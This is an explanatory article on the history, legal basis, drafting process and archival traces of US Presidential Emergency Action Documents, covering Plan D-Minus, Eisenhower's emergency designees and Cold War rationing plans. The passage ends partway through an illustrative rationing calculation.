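# Presidential Emergency Action Documents and Secret Legal Authority for Government After an Attack

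## What the documents are and how the public knows about them

Presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that government lawyers draft in advance so that a U.S. president can sign them after a catastrophe. Officials in the Eisenhower administration (1953–1961) wrote the first ones as part of planning for nuclear war, and later administrations kept and revised the collection. The government has never declassified a PEAD and none has leaked, so the public knows about them only from other papers that mention them. There is also no reliable sign that a president has used one.

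The fullest official definition of PEADs comes from the *FY 2018 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law and reviews draft presidential orders. The OLC described PEADs to Congress as "pre-coordinated legal documents" that carry out a president's decision, or pass on a president's request, when an emergency "disrupts normal governmental or legislative processes". "Pre-coordinated" means that the agencies have already commented on the text. The OLC added that the portfolio as a whole is classified Secret, the middle of the three American levels, but that each document becomes unclassified once the president signs it. The public could then read it in principle, though the government does not necessarily publish unclassified documents.

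Eisenhower's planners wanted such papers because a nuclear strike on Washington could make the usual procedures impossible. Ordinarily, a president asks Congress for new powers and sends draft orders around the government for lawyers to check. A strike could kill the president and most of Congress, leaving a successor with few staff and minutes in which to act. Officials in the 1950s took that possibility seriously enough to write a separate plan for it, Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus. According to The Black Vault's *Federal Emergency Plan D / Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs)*, a page in an online archive of government records, D-Minus was to guide the federal government just after a "devastating" attack, whether or not anyone had seen it coming. PEADs are the legal paperwork for this kind of planning, which is called continuity of government and aims to keep lawful leaders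 alive, in place and able to act after a catastrophe.

Later PEADs also cover other emergencies in which government cannot work normally, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that has collected more records on PEADs than anyone else outside government. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (2018) likewise describes its PEAD holdings as drafts "for various possible events".

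### The three forms and the law behind them

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch. A proclamation usually announces to the country that a condition exists, such as an emergency, and the announcement may have legal consequences. A message to Congress has no legal force of its own, because the president is only reporting or requesting something.

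An FBI memorandum of June 19, 1958 best describes the first two forms. Alan Belmont, an assistant director of the bureau, had just received six PEADs from the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency then in charge of planning for war, and he summarised each for a superior. His summary is in the FBI's *Defense Plans Presidential Emergency Action Documents* (2011), a file released under the Freedom of Information Act. Three of the six were proclamations. One declared an unlimited national emergency after an armed attack, one provided for the control of enemy aliens, and one suspended habeas corpus and authorised arrests, searches and seizures. The other three were executive orders. One let every executive agency classify defense information, one allowed the civil defense administrator to direct other agencies to lend staff and supplies, and one stopped publication of the *Federal Register*,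 the government's daily journal of orders and regulations, and set up a substitute.

The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Binder* (2022) lists a later set of drafts, from January 1989, that archivists withheld. One is a "Presidential Message to Congress and Joint Resolution". A joint resolution is a form of legislation, so the drafters had apparently written both the president's request and the text for Congress to pass. Accounts that describe PEADs as a stock of decrees tend to leave out documents of this kind. In at least some of the papers, the drafters assumed that a legislature would still exist and that the president would need its vote.

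Drafting an order in advance creates no new authority. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, wrote in a study of presidential directives that the power to issue one must come from the Constitution or a statute. This applies to PEADs too, so whether a given one would be lawful depends on the source of authority the president relies on to issue it.

Much of the president's emergency authority comes from statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare a national emergency, which makes available powers that Congress has placed in other laws. The Brennan Center has counted 150 provisions containing such powers. The act itself grants none. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, points out that the act also does not define "national emergency", require the president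 to make specific findings, or provide for review by a court.

The other possible source is inherent power, which a president claims directly from the Constitution without an act of Congress. This is much more contentious, since the Constitution has no general emergency clause and the limits of any such power depend on what presidents, courts and legislators can get one another to accept. The Brennan Center found in *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) that some early PEADs rested on broad claims of this kind.

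Discussions of PEADs also refer to habeas corpus and martial law. Habeas corpus is the right of a detained person to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. The Constitution allows its suspension only when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion. Martial law is rule by military authority in place of civilian government and courts. Sean Morales-Doyle of the Brennan Center argues in *Trump Can’t Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections* (2026) that the president has no power to declare martial law. Yet the Brennan Center lists "various forms of martial law" among the measures in past PEADs. If both statements are right, officials have drafted orders that no president could lawfully sign, so the existence of a draft is poor evidence that the president has the power it relies on.

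### How many there are

The OLC has given Congress a figure of 56 at least twice. Its *2014 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2013) referred to "the current 56 documents", and its submission for fiscal 2018 to "approximately 56". The Brennan Center reads the George W. Bush administration's papers as showing that a review in those years added eight PEADs and withdrew none, bringing the total to 56 by 2008. That implies there were 48 when the administration began, but this number is much less certain than the official figure of 56 because it depends on the Brennan Center's reading of records with most of their substance removed.

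PEADs existed by 1958, when Belmont had six of them, but in the same budget papers the OLC told Congress that it "first prepared" the series in 1989. The most likely explanation is that the OLC wrote a new set that year to replace the older ones. The January 1989 drafts fit that explanation, and so does a classified letter of April 1989 from Douglas Kmiec, who had been running the OLC, to Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser. The letter is an item in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Continuity Emergency Documents* (2022).

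The number of documents is a poor measure of how much power they contain. Of Belmont's six, one extended the authority to classify documents and another suspended habeas corpus. There may also be more than fifty-six. William Arkin, a journalist and former army intelligence analyst who has long studied these plans, reviewed the Bush papers for the Brennan Center and noticed that they deal almost entirely with civilian agencies. He suggested that officials discussed the military side at a higher level of classification. That would explain the gap, but the file is heavily censored, so the absence of military material is weak evidence that other documents exist.

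Two more recent OLC submissions, the *FY 2020 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2019) and the *FY 2025 Congressional Submission* (2024), do not mention PEADs. The office may have finished its work on them or simply stopped describing it.

### What the archives have released

Three groups of records are useful, some much more than others. The FBI reviewed 275 pages of the file that holds Belmont's memorandum and released 82. The papers date from 1958 to 1979. Because FBI agents had to know what each order would require of them, they described the orders' contents in a way that budget officials never do. A companion file, the FBI's *Defense Plans Department of Justice* (2011), covers the department's own war plans from 1955 to 1982.

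The George W. Bush library has the largest known collection on PEADs. The *Inventory for FOIA Request 2015-0067-F* (2018) lists 52 folders containing approximately 6,812 pages. The Brennan Center obtained more than 500 of those pages, and the library withheld about 6,000 in full as classified. The library's archivists describe most of the collection as concerning the scheduling and tracking of drafts, so even full release might yield fewer orders than the page count suggests.

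When archivists withhold a document from a folder, they replace it with a sheet that lists its type, title, length and date, along with a code for the legal ground for withholding it. "P1" marks classified national security information and "P5" marks confidential advice to the president. Such sheets show that there was a two-page draft of an executive order coded D-404, with four pages of comments, but the public does not know what it would have ordered. Another sheet, in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs)* (2022), lists a 52-page presentation on the project to update the documents.

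The Clinton Presidential Library lists approximately 7,793 pages in response to a request about PEADs, but most of them are about other subjects. The request also asked for records on emergency powers and authorities in general, and the archivists mostly found papers on economic sanctions, planning for a mass migration, and the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000. Only two groups of emails in the container list are labeled PEAD, one from April 1994 and one from 1999 and 2000. A second release by the library, of 347 electronic items, consists mainly of press releases and more correspondence about the year 2000.

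### How far to trust a claim about them

Claims about PEADs come in three grades, and writers on the subject often run them together.

The most reliable sources are statements in official records. These include Belmont's summary, the OLC's definition and count, and a December 2008 letter in the George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Completed Presidential Emergency Action Documents Project* (2022), in which the OLC sent the White House an updated portfolio of "standby" documents. These records are good evidence of what officials had on file when they were written, but they go out of date. Belmont's memorandum, for example, is a sound basis for saying that a 1958 PEAD suspended habeas corpus, but not for saying that one does so in 2026.

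Researchers also use fragments to infer what the missing text probably contained. In a memorandum of June 2008, a Bush official noted that the OLC was still revising one Justice Department PEAD "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion". That month the court had decided *Boumediene v. Bush*, which recognised the right of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay to challenge their detention in court. The Brennan Center concluded that the opinion must be *Boumediene*, and that the old orders suspending habeas corpus had therefore survived in some form. The date and the department make the first conclusion convincing, but the second is weaker, because a ruling on detention would oblige lawyers to revise any paper that dealt with detaining people, including one that left the courts open. The Brennan Center reasons similarly from officials' notes on communications law and on passports, and those inferences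 are also probable rather than certain.

The recollections of former officials are the weakest grade of evidence. Joel McCleary, who worked in Jimmy Carter's White House, has spoken publicly about PEADs since 2020. In August 2026 Raw Story, in *Stephen Miller's 'extraordinary secret powers' alarm ex-White House insider* (2026), relayed his warning that a few little-known powers "essentially" allow the Trump administration to "upend the Constitution". Raw Story got this from the journalist Seymour Hersh, who got it from McCleary. McCleary left the White House no later than January 1981. He may well remember accurately what people said about the papers then, but they have been rewritten at least twice since, in 1989 and 2008.

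Hersh has gone further, writing that PEADs have already enabled Donald Trump and earlier presidents to detain civilians, seize property and impose martial law. No public official record supports this, and the Brennan Center, a critic of the documents, wrote in 2022 that none had ever been "leaked, declassified, or deployed". Presidents can detain people and seize property under ordinary statutes, so these actions alone do not show that a PEAD was used.

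The public does not know what the documents contain now. The last official count dates from the budget request for fiscal 2018, the last substantial set of released papers stops in 2008, and the only detailed official summary of particular orders is from the Cold War. Present-tense claims that PEADs suspend habeas corpus or censor the press nearly always rest on evidence that is decades old.

Some popular accounts contain plainer errors. One is the claim that no known memorandum after 1979 refers to PEADs, which the Bush papers disprove. Another is that the Church Committee exposed, in 1973, the president's power to seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, did not exist until 1975. The 1973 findings came from the Senate's Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency. The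 two are easy to confuse because Senator Frank Church co-chaired the special committee and later chaired the committee known by his name. The special committee compiled some 470 emergency provisions from published statutes, and its work led to the National Emergencies Act. Its list is sometimes quoted as though it described the contents of the secret orders, which the committee had not set out to catalogue.

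## How the orders are drafted, approved, stored and put into force

A PEAD is first assigned to a particular agency, whose staff write or revise the text. Lawyers at the Justice Department and the White House then check it, and the finished document is stored until a president signs it or officials decide to update it. The clearest account of these steps is a briefing on a project to update the whole collection, prepared for a White House meeting on May 6, 2004, and now in the George W. Bush Presidential Library.

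### From the agency to the president's desk

The schedule in the briefing has eight steps over twenty months. After a kick-off meeting, each agency could discuss its papers with the Justice Department and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and then had to submit a plan for reviewing them. The agencies in charge of each PEAD would revise it. The Justice Department would review it for legal sufficiency, FEMA would prepare it for the White House, and White House staff would then review it themselves. Finally, FEMA would print and distribute the updated set.

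The briefers counted 48 PEADs, so the Brennan Center's starting figure is supported by an official paper and is firmer than an inference from censored records. They also listed 71 lead roles for those 48 documents, which means many had two or more lead agencies. The White House and the Defense Department each led on fourteen. Defense's share is hard to reconcile with William Arkin's observation that the Bush papers deal almost entirely with civilian agencies, although a department can lead on an order about, say, shipping that gives soldiers no new role.

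On November 30 of that year, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, which had absorbed FEMA in 2003, emailed the White House a status chart and explained that drafts passed through the department on their way to the Justice Department for final review. Two days later, a member of the National Security Council staff reported by email that three PEADs had arrived from the OLC and asked who should read them. These were the first to arrive, seven months after the project began.

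Officials carried some drafts between offices by hand. A receipt in the same folder shows that the Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the council two packages marked Secret, one of 10 pages and one of 24. The smaller one was probably D-601, an executive order assigned to that office. Archivists withheld a D-601 file from the same place in the folder that contained a three-page order, six pages of comments and a summary.

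The OLC reviews each text for "form and legality", as it does every executive order. Form covers matters such as the title and citations, and legality means whether the president has the authority the text relies on. The Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance* describes the same duty and lists 39 attorneys for the office. When they review an ordinary order, those attorneys know what has happened and what the president wants to do about it, but they must judge a PEAD's legality for an emergency that has not occurred, and a president may rely on their judgment years later.

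The cover page of the set that the OLC prepared in 1989, dated April, names two approving officials, both from the executive branch: the director of FEMA and the assistant attorney general who heads the OLC. A FEMA records manual (2000) says that PEADs include cover sheets from the Justice Department addressed to the president. These sheets are probably meant to tell a president in a hurry what the document does and that lawyers have cleared it.

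### What a file contains

For nearly every PEAD in the 1989 binder, the archivists withheld a summary, the draft and a set of comments. The comments are often longer than the order. A-101, a two-page proclamation, has three pages of comments, and B-202, a two-page executive order, has nine. The comments are more likely notes for the user on what the order would do and which law supports it than remarks that agencies sent in, because FEMA and the OLC kept them in the approved binder.

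The archivists' sheets for this binder cover 25 PEADs: eleven executive orders (one paired with a proclamation), seven other proclamations, five messages and two "commissions" (B-103 and B-104). The OLC does not mention commissions in its definition of a PEAD. Presidents normally use a commission to appoint someone to an office, so these two may have been meant for filling posts quickly, perhaps at the emergency agencies that planners expected to set up.

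Three of the files, A-102, A-104 and A-201, each combine a message to Congress with a joint resolution. A-201 fits both into two pages. Congress could pass, amend or ignore the resolutions, so these files are useful only if enough members survive and can meet.

Each code has a series letter and three digits, and the first digit seems to mark a group within the series. A second binder at the George W. Bush Presidential Library contains a status list dated December 6, 2004, with 50 entries. Officials marked two entries as newly developed, which is consistent with the 48 that the briefers had counted in May.

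| Series | Entries, December 2004 | Agencies in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | White House |
| B | 7 | Mostly the White House |
| C | 2 | National Archives, including its office that oversees classification |
| D | 14 | Usually one agency, such as Energy, Commerce or Treasury |
| E | 5 | State, Treasury and Homeland Security, usually in pairs |
| F | 5 | Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and State, usually jointly |
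| G | 8 | Defense, jointly with Homeland Security, Transportation or Health and Human Services |

The agency in charge of a document sometimes suggests what it contains. The National Archives publishes the *Federal Register* and houses the office that oversees the classification system, and two of the executive orders in Alan Belmont's 1958 memorandum dealt with those subjects. The two papers in series C, which were also executive orders in 1989, probably derive from the 1958 orders, though nobody outside the government can check.

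In 2004, officials also marked six entries as "core" without explaining the word. Two of them, A-104 and A-201, had been requests to Congress in 1989. If the codes kept their meaning, both were still requests to Congress in 2004. This is likely but not certain, because the Justice Department seems to have produced a new A-104 that year.

### Storage and signature

The 1989 cover has a FEMA control number and a space for a copy number, which suggests that FEMA tracked individual copies. The finding aid of the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library lists divider tabs and cover sheets among the drafts, as one would expect of binders meant for quick use. Officials also seem to have placed copies in advance where people would need them. The evidence for this is mainly the title of an FBI file, *Presidential Emergency Action Documents, Pre-Positioning Program* (2016). The bureau released 16 pages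 of it and withheld 189, most of them so that other parts of the Justice Department or FEMA could review them.

A note in the 1989 binder says the binder is marked Secret because of the "association" of all the material in it, meaning that the papers are sensitive as a set, though some might be harmless alone. The note still forbids releasing even a paragraph before the president signs, unless the office that wrote it gives written permission.

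A PEAD becomes an order when the president signs it. It then has the same standing as any other executive order or proclamation, so agencies carry it out, people can challenge it in court, and a later president can revoke it. Procedures for this stage are nearly as old as the documents. The White House's *Procedures for presidential actions and documents*, dated June 1, 1959, covered the situations described in the Federal Emergency Plan. It described emergency actions as ones that make national policy, assign responsibilities and delegate authority. Delegation is important after an attack because a president who can reach only a few people may need to pass decisions on to whoever is still at work.

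### Plan D and other emergencies

Cold War planners sorted their papers by the kind of crisis. Mobilization Plan C gave directions for the three weeks before a nuclear war, according to The Black Vault, and Plan D-Minus applied after the attack. The papers for Plan D were mainly executive orders that a president could issue under existing authority without consulting Congress.

FEMA also kept a file of draft legislation for the president to send to Congress in contingencies "other than a Plan D situation". These were crises that called for nationwide emergency measures but fell short of that attack. By the early 1980s the file held a declaration of war with blanks to fill in, a bill to let the treasury secretary change the size or design of coins, and a bill to waive interest on late income tax for people whose cities had been destroyed.

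The 1989 binder's classification derives from Annex A of Plan D, as revised in May 1980, yet the binder includes the three joint resolutions, which are requests to Congress. It therefore does not fit a division in which Plan D papers are orders and the other papers are requests. Either Plan D had always included some requests to Congress, or FEMA and the OLC merged the Plan D papers with the others when they rewrote the collection.

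The range of emergencies the documents covered also grew. Plan D assumed a nuclear attack, but by 2004 the official definition depended only on whether government could work normally, not on what had caused the emergency. FEMA's 2000 manual was even looser, describing documents for use in a national emergency that the president has declared. Presidents declare national emergencies to impose economic sanctions while Congress and the courts work as usual, so read literally, that condition is easy to meet. A definition in a records manual does not bind a president, but the official descriptions contain little that would rule out using a PEAD in a lesser crisis anyway.

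### Revisions since 1989

The Bush administration may have inherited a review or begun one early, since its files include a memorandum of February 19, 2002 titled "Final PEAD Review & Update". The larger effort began with a kick-off meeting on April 22, 2004. Homeland Security coordinated it, FEMA acted as secretariat, and the OLC did the legal work. Agencies had to revise their existing PEADs, propose any new ones, and rank them so that the most critical got attention first. Each department's general counsel also had to summarise the emergency powers the department head already held.

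According to the Brennan Center, one official called the work an "urgent and compelling security effort", and further reviews followed in 2006 and 2008. These reviews look more like stages of one long project than separate projects. The schedule allowed twenty months, but the OLC did not send the White House the completed portfolio until December 2008, more than four and a half years after the project began. Of the eight documents added by then, three dealt with communications. The Justice Department had apparently drafted another addition, B-105, in June 2003, before the project formally began.

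The Office of Legal Counsel began reviewing the presidential emergency action documents again in fiscal 2012. In its March 2013 budget submission, it told Congress that the National Security Staff had asked it to make sure each one reflected current law and suited the emergency it was written for. The office expected this to take hundreds of hours and to finish by December 2013. It had 27 attorney positions for all its work, and it complained that keeping up with its other duties had become "exceedingly difficult".

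Four years later, in its submission for fiscal 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel reported that it "has begun" a legal review under presidential direction, and gave no completion date. The earlier review may have stalled, but the submission came from a new administration, so the Trump White House may have ordered a second one.

On January 19, 2025, the day before leaving office, Joe Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy. With the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), he also repealed most of the continuity order that Trump had signed in December 2020. On March 18, Trump signed the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), an executive order that gave the national security adviser 180 days to review all national continuity policies and recommend changes. The order does not mention PEADs, but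 they are part of continuity planning, and a change in who does what after an attack could make some of them out of date.

### The argument over preparing orders in advance

The main argument for writing emergency orders in peacetime is that lawyers write better ones when they are calm and have time to look up the statute, ask the agency whether the order would work, and cut unnecessary powers. Frightened officials with only an hour would be more likely to claim every power they could. The files give this argument some support. They show nine pages of notes on a two-page order and hundreds of hours of review, which nobody could manage on the day of an attack.

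The early PEADs suggest that drafting emergency orders in peacetime does not make them restrained. In 1958, officials drafted a suspension of habeas corpus even though they had no attack to respond to. Lawyers have more time in peacetime, but they still draft broad powers because they are planning for the worst case they can imagine. An order that might be defensible after a nuclear war then stays in the binder, available for a much smaller emergency. The Bush-era review was not especially calm either, since officials carried it out after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and with further attacks in mind.

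A ready text also makes an order easier to issue. Normally a president who wants an extreme measure needs someone to draft it and someone to clear it, and either of them may object, delay or resign. A PEAD has already been drafted and cleared. The Brennan Center describes the documents as ready to sign "the moment one of those scenarios comes to pass". That readiness is their purpose, but it also makes them dangerous. The next administration can remove any restraint that an earlier one wrote into a text, without a vote in Congress.

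Whether drafting these documents in advance helps depends largely on what a president would do without them. If the president would act anyway, a text that lawyers have checked is probably better than an improvised one, and officials can compare the president's demands with it. If the president would otherwise have hesitated or gone to Congress, having the documents ready makes things worse. The case for preparation is therefore strongest for documents that keep institutions running, such as a request to Congress or a substitute for the *Federal Register*, and weakest for orders that take away rights, because delay and objections are a large part of what protects those rights.

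### Where the process could fail

The prepared orders cannot take effect if nobody can sign them. The president may be dead or out of reach, and two survivors may each believe they are next in line. A successor may also never have seen the binder before, and would then be signing based on a summary and a cover sheet.

A valid presidential signature may be hard to prove after an attack on Washington. Officials can ordinarily look up an order in the *Federal Register* or telephone the White House, but neither may be possible then, and one of the 1958 PEADs would have stopped publication of the *Register*. An official in another city could check the wording of an order against a copy stored there in advance, but could not confirm that the president had signed it. An impostor who obtained a copy could also use it to forge an order.

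Texts also go out of date. In May 2004 the briefers still listed the Transportation Department as a lead agency on nine PEADs and did not list Homeland Security, although Homeland Security had taken over the Coast Guard from Transportation more than a year earlier. By December the status list named Homeland Security on about a dozen and Transportation on one. If a president had signed the old papers in between, some of them might have given orders to a department that no longer controlled the Coast Guard's ships. Changes in the law can also make a text out of date, as the OLC found with the Supreme Court opinion of June 2008.

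Finally, officials may refuse to carry out an order. If a president ordered arrests, for example, FBI agents would have to make them. The drafting process makes refusal less likely, because the agencies helped to write the orders and the OLC has cleared them. The executive branch follows the OLC's opinions unless a higher authority overrules them. An agent with doubts would be disagreeing with government lawyers who had made their judgment years earlier, with a different emergency in mind. In normal times the agent's superiors could ask the OLC whether its view still held, but after an attack there might be nobody there to ask.

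## Rationing, requisition and the emergency agencies

Many of the early PEADs dealt with the economy rather than with arrests. They would have set up temporary agencies to control food, fuel, transport and labor in the surviving parts of the country. The best guide to them is the declassified *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959), which describes each presidential order in a line or two. The plan came from the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, which ran civil defense and planned the war economy under Eisenhower.

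### The country that Plan D-Minus assumed

The planners imagined a Soviet attack that would kill 48 million Americans, injure another 12 million and leave about 120 million unhurt. Nobody could work in Washington, but a relocated presidential office would still give orders. The country as a whole would have enough food but would have difficulty moving it, because many wholesale warehouses stood in the cities under attack. The planners expected money to be a worse problem, with credit collapsing in the damaged areas, the prices of some essentials soaring, and people turning to barter, looting and "unorganized confiscation".

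Planners sorted the president's papers by urgency. The president would consider "H-hour" actions on learning of an attack, "D-day" actions as soon as possible that day, and "reserve" actions once conditions showed a need for them. The plan also partly solved the problem of proving that a president had signed a document. Each document had a code word, and agencies kept the list of code words in a sealed envelope, in a different safe from the documents. An agency that received the right word was to open the envelope, find the matching order and carry it out without further instructions. A forger would have needed the current word as well as a copy of the order.

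The drafters relied on statutes for legal authority where they could. Where no statute existed and waiting for one would endanger the country, they relied on the president's "extraordinary powers" under the Constitution and planned to ask Congress for legislation as soon as possible. The plan lists more than a dozen such bills, along with a resolution in which Congress would ratify what the president had already done. It thus combined orders with requests to Congress, as the 1989 binder did thirty years later.

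### The agencies and their powers

Under Plan D-Minus, the existing departments would have done most of the work at first. The president would have created several of the new emergency agencies, including those for food and manpower, only if conditions required them.

| Emergency agency | When the president would create it | Eisenhower's choice to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | H-hour | Theodore Koop, a CBS vice-president |
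| Communications | D-day | Frank Stanton, president of CBS |
| Stabilization (prices, wages and rents) | D-day | William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve |
| Transport | D-day | Frank Pace of General Dynamics, then George Baker of Harvard Business School |
| Food | Reserve | Ezra Taft Benson, agriculture secretary |
| Manpower | Reserve | James Mitchell, labor secretary |
| Housing | Reserve | Aksel Nielsen, a Denver businessman |
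| Energy and minerals | Reserve | John Ed Warren, an oilman and banker |
| Production | Reserve | Harold Boeschenstein, president of Owens-Corning Fiberglas |
| Health | Reserve | None known |

The director of the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization would have coordinated all this for the president, using directives written in advance. One delegated the power to requisition private property, and others covered seizing factories, housing refugees and managing labor. The plan defines requisition as taking property or services whether or not the owner is willing. According to the plan, the Fifth Amendment guarantees the owner fair payment. Under allocation, which is milder, the government decides which users get a scarce material, but the owner still sells it.

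The plan left ordinary government to the states and cities for as long as they could manage it. A federal official could take over where a state was "unable or unwilling" to perform essential functions. The word "unwilling" would have let Washington override a governor who was able to govern but disagreed with federal policy.

### Eisenhower's letters

Eisenhower had picked people to run most of these agencies a year before the plan was finished. On March 6, 1958, he issued letters to six private citizens, two cabinet secretaries and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to CONELRAD's *President Eisenhower Designated Private Citizens to Take Control of the Government* (2004). He issued a tenth in 1959, when Baker replaced Pace. CONELRAD, a website about Cold War culture, obtained copies of the letters from Eisenhower's presidential library. Only the letter to Koop, the designated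 censor, was still classified when CONELRAD published.

Ye (2004) interviewed Stanton, then 96, for the Associated Press report *Ike's Plan to Let Business Leaders Take Over the Country*. Stanton had gone to the White House a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. He had no experience of government and was "surprised and startled by the breadth of the assignment", which was to keep the country's telephone, radio and television systems running after a nuclear attack.

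CONELRAD called its longer article "This Letter Will Constitute Your Authority". If that phrase comes from the letters, as seems likely, each letter served as an appointment, and its holder could start work without hearing from the president again. Separate executive orders would have created the agencies and set out their functions, so a designee would have had a title but no agency to run until the relevant order was signed.

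The letters had no expiry date, as History News Network's *Atomic Secrets* (2006) points out, and they remained in force after Eisenhower left office. The White House never announced the appointments, so the Senate had no chance to question private citizens who might control a large part of the economy. The condition for using the letters may also have been easy to meet. Frederick Dutton, an assistant to President Kennedy, described them as giving authority over parts of the economy and "total society" if a national emergency was declared. Harry Truman's 1950 declaration, made during the Korean War, was still in force when Dutton wrote.

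Dutton told McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, about the letters in late May 1961, four months after Kennedy took office, and raised them again on August 19. He wrote that they had gone to ten private citizens. That was wrong for 1958, when Benson and Mitchell were still in the government, but nearly right by 1961, because both had left with Eisenhower. Kennedy had inherited a plan under which Benson, a former agriculture secretary from the other party, might claim the right to run the nation's food supply.

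Andrew Goodpaster, who had been Eisenhower's staff secretary, told Ye that the president wanted capable people to reinforce "whatever elements of the government survived". This is a reasonable defense of recruiting outsiders, but it does not explain the secrecy. From 1956 the government also had an executive reserve of people trained to fill senior posts in an emergency. The congressional audit office's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (GAO, 1983) describes it as a government-wide program to recruit business executives and other civilians. Eisenhower could have recruited his administrators the same way, with a term of office and some public record of who they were.

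CONELRAD's title overstates what the designees would have controlled. Each would have run one agency, under a president and a director of mobilization. The more serious worry is whether anyone could have checked them. Conaty, in *The Atomic Midwife*, a legal history based on Eisenhower's papers, concludes that neither Congress nor the courts could have resisted effectively. One difficulty Conaty examines is that legislators would have had few independent sources of information about how bad the crisis was or how long it would last. The officials rationing food, for example, would also have been the only people who knew how much was left.

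### The freeze order

By 1980, planners had gathered much of this machinery under an Office of Defense Resources. The Reagan Library's partly declassified folder *FG378 (EMPB) (606607) (1)* (2026) includes a secret survey from December 1982 that describes the arrangement. A working group of officials conducted the survey to find out which economic controls the government could legally impose in an emergency. The group counted 22 PEADs in the May 1980 revision of Plan D, fewer than half of the 48 that officials listed in 2004.

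PEAD-5, one of the 22, was the executive order creating the new office. Its director would immediately have issued prepared actions, beginning with a general freeze. This would have fixed all prices, wages and rents, banned all retail sales except perishable food and health items, and begun rationing selected essentials. State governors, acting under state law, would have run the rationing and the ban on sales. Another action would have created an Economic Stabilization Agency that could license businesses. Licensing makes enforcement easier because an agency can close a shop by withdrawing its license, without prosecuting the owner.

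The working group found no statute that would support such a program. Congress had passed a broad law on price and wage controls in 1970 but let it expire in 1974, and no law in force allowed general rationing of consumer goods. The group also quoted FEMA's view that a president could "rarely" justify an action solely by the power of commander in chief. The order to close nearly every shop in the country, which would have affected the most people, was therefore among those with the weakest legal support.

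### The draft Defense Resources Act

For crises short of a nuclear attack, the planners meant to ask Congress first. The working group noticed that the organization charts for a nuclear attack and for a lesser crisis were identical, with the same office and the same stabilization agency. Under Plan D these bodies "would require no Congressional action", but in a lesser crisis they depended on a bill called the Draft Defense Resources Act.

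Officials had been considering such a bill for decades. *Managing Armageddon* (Funigiello 1990) records that Jack Gorrie, who led wartime resource planning under Truman, discussed standby emergency legislation in June 1952, just after the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Plan D-Minus included a 1959 bill, the War Resources Act, with thirteen headings, among them requisition, plant seizure, price control and censorship. The Defense Resources Act, drafted in November 1972, covers so many of the same subjects in a similar order that it is almost certainly based on the earlier bill. The 1959 bill had a heading for control of employment between consumer credit and labor disputes. The 1972 draft goes directly from credit to labor disputes, so the drafters had apparently dropped the power to direct workers or moved it elsewhere.

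On March 2, 1983, Reagan administration officials briefed a House subcommittee on economic stabilization, and the published record includes the text of the draft act. The main parts of the Defense Production Act, the standing law on wartime industry, were due to expire on March 31, so legislators had a reason to ask what powers the administration had and what others it wanted.

The draft would have given the president very broad powers, which he could have used without declaring a national emergency. Title V would have let him seize industrial plants. Title VII covered prices, wages, rents and rationing, and the only explicit limit the working group found in it was that the president had to control prices and wages together. Title X would have let him censor mail, cable, radio, television and other communications crossing the national border whenever he thought public safety demanded it.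 Title II protected property owners by tying the government's powers to the Fifth Amendment.

The draft was thus hardly more restrained than the secret orders, but outsiders could read it, and Congress could have narrowed it, given it an end date or rejected it. Congress never enacted it. The administration also drafted a simpler bill, the Economic Stabilization Act of July 1983, for cases where submitting the full one was not feasible. It covered only prices, wages, salaries and rents, and is described in a second folder from the Reagan Library (2026). Officials were still not consistently open about their plans. They classified their January 1984 amendments to the Defense Resources Act as Confidential, ten months after the public briefing.

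### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law in force that most resembles these drafts. It was passed during the Korean War and originally included powers to requisition goods and control prices and wages, but Congress let those lapse in 1953. The act still lets the president allocate scarce materials, pay to expand production and require companies to fill government orders ahead of others.

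According to the 1982 survey, a president may use the allocation power when a material is scarce and essential and the government cannot otherwise meet national defense needs. The survey also found that the act's legislative history explicitly rules out rationing consumer goods at the retail level. A president could therefore direct diesel to farms and hospitals but could not use this act to issue ration cards to drivers.

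Presidents use the Defense Production Act in situations well short of war. Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* that Donald Trump invoked it in October 2026 to increase oil production, after formally determining that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense. The decision was public, rested on a statute, and aimed to increase supply rather than limit what households could buy. It also shows how broadly a president can interpret "national defense" in ordinary politics. The act reduces a president's need for a secret order to influence industry, but a president would still need other authority to freeze wages or ration bread.

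### A worked example

Suppose fallout and broken railways cut off a region of 500,000 people, and officials expect the first outside shipment in 40 days. The figures in this example are illustrative, except for the staffing numbers from earlier wars. Shops hold 10 billion kilocalories of food. Another 20 billion are in warehouses and grain elevators owned by five companies.

If 500,000 people share 30 billion kilocalories of food and each eats 2,000 a day, the food will last 30 days. To make it last 40, officials must cut the daily ration to 1,500 kilocalories each. Most healthy adults could live on that for six weeks, though they would be hungry and would work badly.

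Officials must stop panic buying before they can ration anything. If a quarter of the population bought enough food for a month of normal eating, they would remove 7.5 billion kilocalories, or three quarters of what the shops hold. This is the practical reason for banning retail sales until people have ration cards.

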